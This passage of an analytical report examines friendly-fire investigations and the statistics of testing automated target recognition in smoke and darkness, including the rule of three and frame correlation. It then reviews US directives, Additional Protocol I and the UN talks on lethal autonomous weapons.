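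A protected route into the airfield might have prevented the Patriot from firing on the Tornado. The British board noted that planners could have taken the Patriot batteries into account when they set the return routes. But if the Patriot could never fire along such a route, a real missile might get through there. The Gettysburg faced the same difficulty, because anti-ship missiles and returning jets both fly towards the carrier. A list of protected sites would have helped in Minab only if someone had known to put the school on it.

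Identifying the Tornado again before firing might well have saved it, since its classification would probably have changed. In the Apache case, the Army's investigator said the crews should have approached the new targets from the south, which would have made the American line's position clearer. The battalion commander disputed that this was a general rule, and none of his pilots whom GAO interviewed had known of such a requirement. A tracker that loses its target in smoke could similarly discard the old label and identify the object again when it reappears.

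Identifying a target again requires new evidence. A second query from the Gettysburg's broken IFF would also have received no reply, and another look at the Apache's display led to the same misreading. At short range, there may also be no time to identify the target again.

The ability to abort an attack helps only if someone discovers the mistake before the weapon arrives. After the first Apache missile hit the Bradley, aborting the attack could have spared the three men whom the second missile injured beside the M113. But nobody on the mission knew then that the vehicles were American, and the M113's crew could not tell them because their radio was broken. In the Gettysburg case, the warning came while the ship was still firing, but the battle watch captain took several times as long to respond as the two launches took. A direct way for any crew member to stop the firing might have protected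 the second jet, if the crew had tested and practised it.

### Causes without error rates

Investigations can show how an accident happened, but not how often the same conditions lead to one. Suppose air defence crews shoot down 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft with a failed transponder and none of the others. Investigators would find a failed transponder in every shootdown, although 9,999 out of 10,000 flights with that failure ended safely. The Navy official who described the IFF software fault said it had affected ships "across the board", and more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting, so the fault cannot explain the shootdown by itself.

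Hindsight is another problem, because once investigators know that a track was a friendly jet, the clues that pointed to a jet stand out more than they did to the crew. The organisation under investigation may also control the evidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), on a different friendly-fire case from the same war, questions whether the Army's inquiry was complete, because the Army had failed to gather evidence and overlooked many documents. In the Gettysburg report, the Navy redacted many of the conclusions and all of the disciplinary actions.

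The three incidents involved human judgement, a radar system with programmed rules and faulty identification equipment, rather than neural networks that classify images, so they provide no estimate of how often a network would mistake a friendly tank for a hostile one in smoke. The problems that followed the first mistake can occur with any source of identification, including a neural network. A crew can still confirm an identification with information from the same source, treat "unknown" as "hostile", or fail to pass on a correction in time.

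In one respect, a neural network would be harder to investigate than the Patriot, whose criteria the British board could examine and judge too broad. A network has no comparable list of rules, so investigators would need the original sensor images and the exact version of the software. They could then remove the smoke, change the background or replace the vehicle in the images and see which change corrected the answer. But the images are lost if the weapon neither transmits them nor stores them somewhere that survives the explosion.

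## How much testing would be enough, and what the rules require

Investigators can explain a single wrong shot, but only repeated trials can show how rare wrong shots are, and rarer errors take more trials to measure. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in every mix of smoke, light and range, an armed force would need far more independent trials than any test described so far has included.

### The rule of three

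A system that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If it wrongly declares 1 friendly vehicle in 1,000 hostile, it has a 90% chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake. The chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the error rate, and this chance falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

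One error during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000 would still have a 63% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials. For a 90% chance of an error-free test, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

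Only trials in which an error could occur count toward measuring its rate. If 5% of the vehicles in a 3,000-vehicle test are friendly, the test contains 150 chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Even if the system made none of these mistakes, the test would show only that its rate of making them is below 2%.

Each result also applies only to the conditions tested. Three levels each of smoke, light and range make 27 combinations, so 3,000 trials per combination would be 81,000 trials in total. At five minutes per trial, including setup, the test would take 675 ten-hour days. Running the test with each of three types of smoke would take 243,000 trials.

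A limit of 1 in 1,000 is only an example, and the right limit depends on how bad a wrong shot is. The table uses the earlier example of a road where 1 object in 20 is hostile and the software flags 95% of the hostile ones. It gives the highest false alarm rate at which a flag alone would justify firing, and how many error-free trials with non-hostile objects it would take to show that the software stays within that rate.

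| Cost of wrong shot : missed hostile | Highest tolerable false alarm rate | Trials per condition | Trials for 27 conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 5% | 60 | 1,620 |
| 4 : 1 | 1.25% | 240 | 6,480 |
| 20 : 1 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 32,400 |
| 100 : 1 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 162,000 |

A well-funded test programme could manage the first two rows. The last two are much harder, and they apply if killing a friendly crew is far worse than letting an enemy escape.

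### Why video does not supply the trials

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, which is also why they inflate benchmark scores. An error in one frame is likely to recur in the next, so the 81,000 frames in 45 minutes of video at 30 frames a second would not count as 81,000 independent trials.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts m frames of one pass into an equivalent number of independent trials:

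effective trials = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between errors in any two frames of the same pass. When r is 0, every frame counts as a separate trial, and when r is 1, the whole pass counts as a single trial. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of all frames, but when it is wrong in one frame, it is wrong in 55% of the other frames of that pass. Then r is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.5.

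At that correlation, 1,800 frames count as about two trials. A faster camera would not help, because the effective number of trials cannot exceed 1/r however many frames it records. Even if r were 0.1, the 1,800 frames would count as only about ten trials.

The US Army's desert recordings of the four vehicles used to test YOLOatr cover nine distances, by day and by night, in 72 one-minute videos with almost 130,000 frames. If r is 0.5, those frames count as only 144 trials. A test with no errors would then show only that the error rate, averaged over all the distances and both times of day, is below about 2%.

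The formula assumes that any two frames of a pass are equally correlated, but frames close together are usually more alike than frames a minute apart. Also, a tester who sees no errors cannot estimate r, because there are no errors to compare. The safe choice is to count each pass as one trial.

Separate passes can be correlated too. A hundred passes by the same tank through the same smoke on one afternoon, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, provide about as much information as 17 independent passes. More passes that afternoon would add little, while testing a different tank on a different day would add much more.

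### What could reduce the number of trials

Testers could start with the worst conditions. If the system passes in thick smoke, in the dark and at the hardest range, they might assume that it would also pass in the other 26 combinations, which would cut the number of trials from 81,000 to 3,000. This works only if they know which combination is worst, which can be hard to predict. YOLOatr did better at night than by day at 5 kilometres, and one drone detector missed more of the larger targets than of the smaller ones.

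A cautious system may make more wrong declarations in thinner smoke than in the thickest smoke, where it seldom declares anything. Suppose it declares a class for 2% of friendly vehicles in thick smoke and calls half of those hostile. In thinner smoke it declares a class for 60% of them and calls 5% of those hostile. It then mistakes 1% of all friendly vehicles for enemies in thick smoke, but 3% in thinner smoke. Testing the worst conditions first is therefore a good way to find a bad system early, but it is less useful for approving a system, which may make more of these mistakes in milder conditions.

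A statistical model can use results from one condition to estimate error rates in others. For example, a tester might assume that thick smoke multiplies the odds of an error by 10 and darkness multiplies them by 5, whatever the other conditions are. The test then has to estimate a few multipliers instead of 27 separate error rates. If the error rate in clear daylight is 1 in 1,000, the model predicts about 5% in thick smoke in darkness. The real rate could be far higher, because smoke and darkness together can hide a tank that neither would hide alone, as in the earlier calculation with photon noise. The tester can add a term for such combined effects, but estimating it takes trials in smoke and darkness together, which the model was meant to avoid. Fitting the model also requires some errors, so it works best for conditions bad enough to produce them.

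Simulated trials cost almost nothing, but their results apply to real smoke only if errors in simulated smoke match those in real smoke, and checking that takes real trials. If a system errs once in 10,000 simulated trials and makes no errors in 300 real ones, the real trials show only that its error rate in real smoke is below 1%, which is a hundred times the simulated rate. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures that testers can try to reproduce in real smoke than for estimating error rates.

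The armed force could also avoid testing most conditions by not using the system in them. If it allows use only in the two thinner levels of smoke, in the two brighter levels of light and at one range, 4 combinations remain, which need 12,000 trials. The system then needs a sensor that detects conditions outside these limits and prevents a declaration.

That sensor can fail as well. Suppose 200 of 1,000 encounters with friendly vehicles are in thick smoke and the sensor misses the smoke in 5% of them. The software then operates in 10 encounters it isn't approved for. If it mistakes one of those 10 vehicles for an enemy, that error uses up the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000. The sensor needs comparatively little testing, however. Sixty independent trials in smoke without a miss would show that it misses smoke less than 5% of the time.

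This seems the most promising of the savings, because it depends least on the recognition software. It is weakest in patchy smoke, because the meter has to measure the path to the target, as it does for calibration, and at short range the smoke may arrive a second before the shot. A smoke meter also cannot detect an unfamiliar type of vehicle. If testers try all 27 combinations and then approve the ones the system passed, they will sometimes approve one that it passed by luck. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 in every combination would pass in one or two of the 27 on average.

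Whatever the method, the result applies only to the version of the software tested. Maven's developers retrained its algorithms overnight for Ukraine, but thousands of smoke trials would take longer than that.

### What humanitarian law requires

Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. This duty applies to each attack, so good test results do not fulfil it in advance. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could therefore approve a system for clear air and bar it in smoke, but would need separate test results for smoke to do so sensibly. Neither rule sets an error rate or mentions poor visibility. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under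 its own rules.

It can also be unclear which system the reviewer should examine. In September 2026, a UN expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers any combination of weapons and technical parts that together find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a weapon elsewhere may fire, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. The combination is then not fixed in advance, and components that are not weapons might need an Article 36 review.

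A new camera can lower a detector's score, so testing with one sensor provides little evidence of how reliably a weapon will recognize targets when its images may come from several. With five interchangeable sensors, 27 test conditions would become 135.

### US directives and faster approvals

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its stated aims include minimising the probability and consequences of failures. It requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as intended against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also stay within limits on time, area and other relevant conditions that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or ask the operator for input. Thick smoke could be one of those conditions, but the directive does not name it. The directive also does not set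 a maximum error rate or a required number of trials.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a decision flowchart and a working group. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the earlier version neither banned such weapons nor required a person in the loop, but did require a senior review unless the weapon was exempt. Officials therefore judge each weapon separately, and outsiders cannot tell from the directive what error rate officials would accept.

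Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an update of the directive as pending. The 90-day deadline for that update passed on September 3, 2026, so readers who rely on the 2023 wording may need to check for a newer version.

An unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, people will check fewer of the software's wrong target declarations before the shot, and its error rate will matter more.

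Some recent US orders aim to speed up approval. On September 28, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approving officials must use existing test results from other services or agencies, issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and complete legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance in November, so the exact terms may differ.

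Sharing results is sensible, because 1,000 trials by one service and 2,000 by another can provide the 3,000 that neither could afford alone. The trials can be combined only if the software, sensor and conditions were the same, so results from clear desert air would not support an approval for a smoky town. The memorandum bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates new risk. A service may therefore be unable to repeat a review to cover smoke unless officials treat smoke as such a change.

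Hegseth's memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delay can do real harm if drones are attacking a base, because the weapon misses targets it could have hit while it is still being tested. But approving it sooner does not make its error rate any better known. If it received interim approval after 300 error-free trials, its error rate could still be as high as 1%.

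The Pentagon is also reorganising testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of September 30, 2026, that gives one office wide influence over autonomous systems. The office is to try a way of buying them that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The article lists a separate task force for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers in such a task force would know the conditions of use well, but they would belong to the body responsible for deploying the system.

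Britain's general directive on military AI, JSP 936, takes a similar approach to the US one. It makes reliability a principle for all such systems rather than setting one error rate for target recognition.

### Reliability in the UN talks

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 it worked on elements of a possible agreement on these weapons. Under its draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 18, 2025), states should make sure that commanders and operators understand a system's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, through tests that include "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The draft also says states should review later changes that significantly affect how a system identifies targets, and take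 measures against automation bias.

The draft also called for limits on target types, area, duration and the number of engagements. These would reduce the harm from a faulty system, because a weapon limited to two attacks can make at most two wrong ones before someone reviews it. They would not keep the weapon within the visibility conditions it was tested in, since smoke can drift into an approved area during an approved hour. The draft set no error rate and did not mention smoke or darkness.

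By July 2026 the wording was stronger. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a new draft requiring the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also called for testing in realistic and variable environments. A hundred tests in one kind of smoke would not satisfy the call for variable environments, and the word "adequately" does not set a number.

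The ICRC proposed two further rules that would change what testers have to show. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. No test of image recognition could settle the bus's status, but under the second rule it would never be a permitted target. Software could still mistake the bus for a tank in smoke, or a friendly tank for a hostile one, so testing would still be needed, though it would have less to cover.

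The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text. The final report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. According to the UN transcript, Turkey told the group that it did not read these words as new legal standards or as requiring constant direct human control.

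Both earlier drafts contain a rule that could matter for smoke, although it does not mention smoke. The rule would prohibit using a system whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A state that had never tested its software in smoke would struggle to show that it could anticipate the effects there. But the state could argue that a general understanding of the weapon is enough, and the rule sets no numerical threshold that would settle the dispute.

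The CCW's Seventh Review Conference took up the report in November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and to receive recommendations on whether it should be binding, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press), citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The references to reliability could return during those two years, but any state can block them.

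### Whether the rules should set an error rate

A numerical limit would make claims testable. A manufacturer can call almost any system "adequately reliable", but a claim of 3,000 independent passes with no friendly vehicle declared hostile can be checked. Officials setting the limit would also have to decide openly how many wrong shots they accept. Vestner's argument for stating an exact level of certainty before an attack applies equally to testing.

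The argument against a numerical limit is that no test can support such precision. The rule of three assumes that future encounters resemble the trials, but an enemy can use a smoke that nobody has tested. A system can also meet a limit on its average error rate if the test is easy. For example, a system that errs in 2% of smoky trials and never in clear air meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 if only 5% of the trials are smoky. Officials might then treat the approved figure as the error rate in combat, much as a reader of YOLOatr's abstract might expect 99.6% at any distance.

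Setting a limit for each condition would answer the second objection but not the first. It would also be expensive, and a strict limit might rule out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would assist. Kogler's faulty aid would fail any strict limit, even though it more than halved friendly fire.

A more modest rule would require developers to report the number of independent passes, the number of errors and the resulting bound on the error rate for each condition. The officials who approve the weapon would then decide what rate is acceptable. For example, a report might list no errors in 400 passes at dusk, at 100 to 200 metres, with a transmittance between 0.2 and 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the error rate. A commander would learn more from an empty row for thick smoke, which shows that the system was not tested in it, than from an overall score of 99%.
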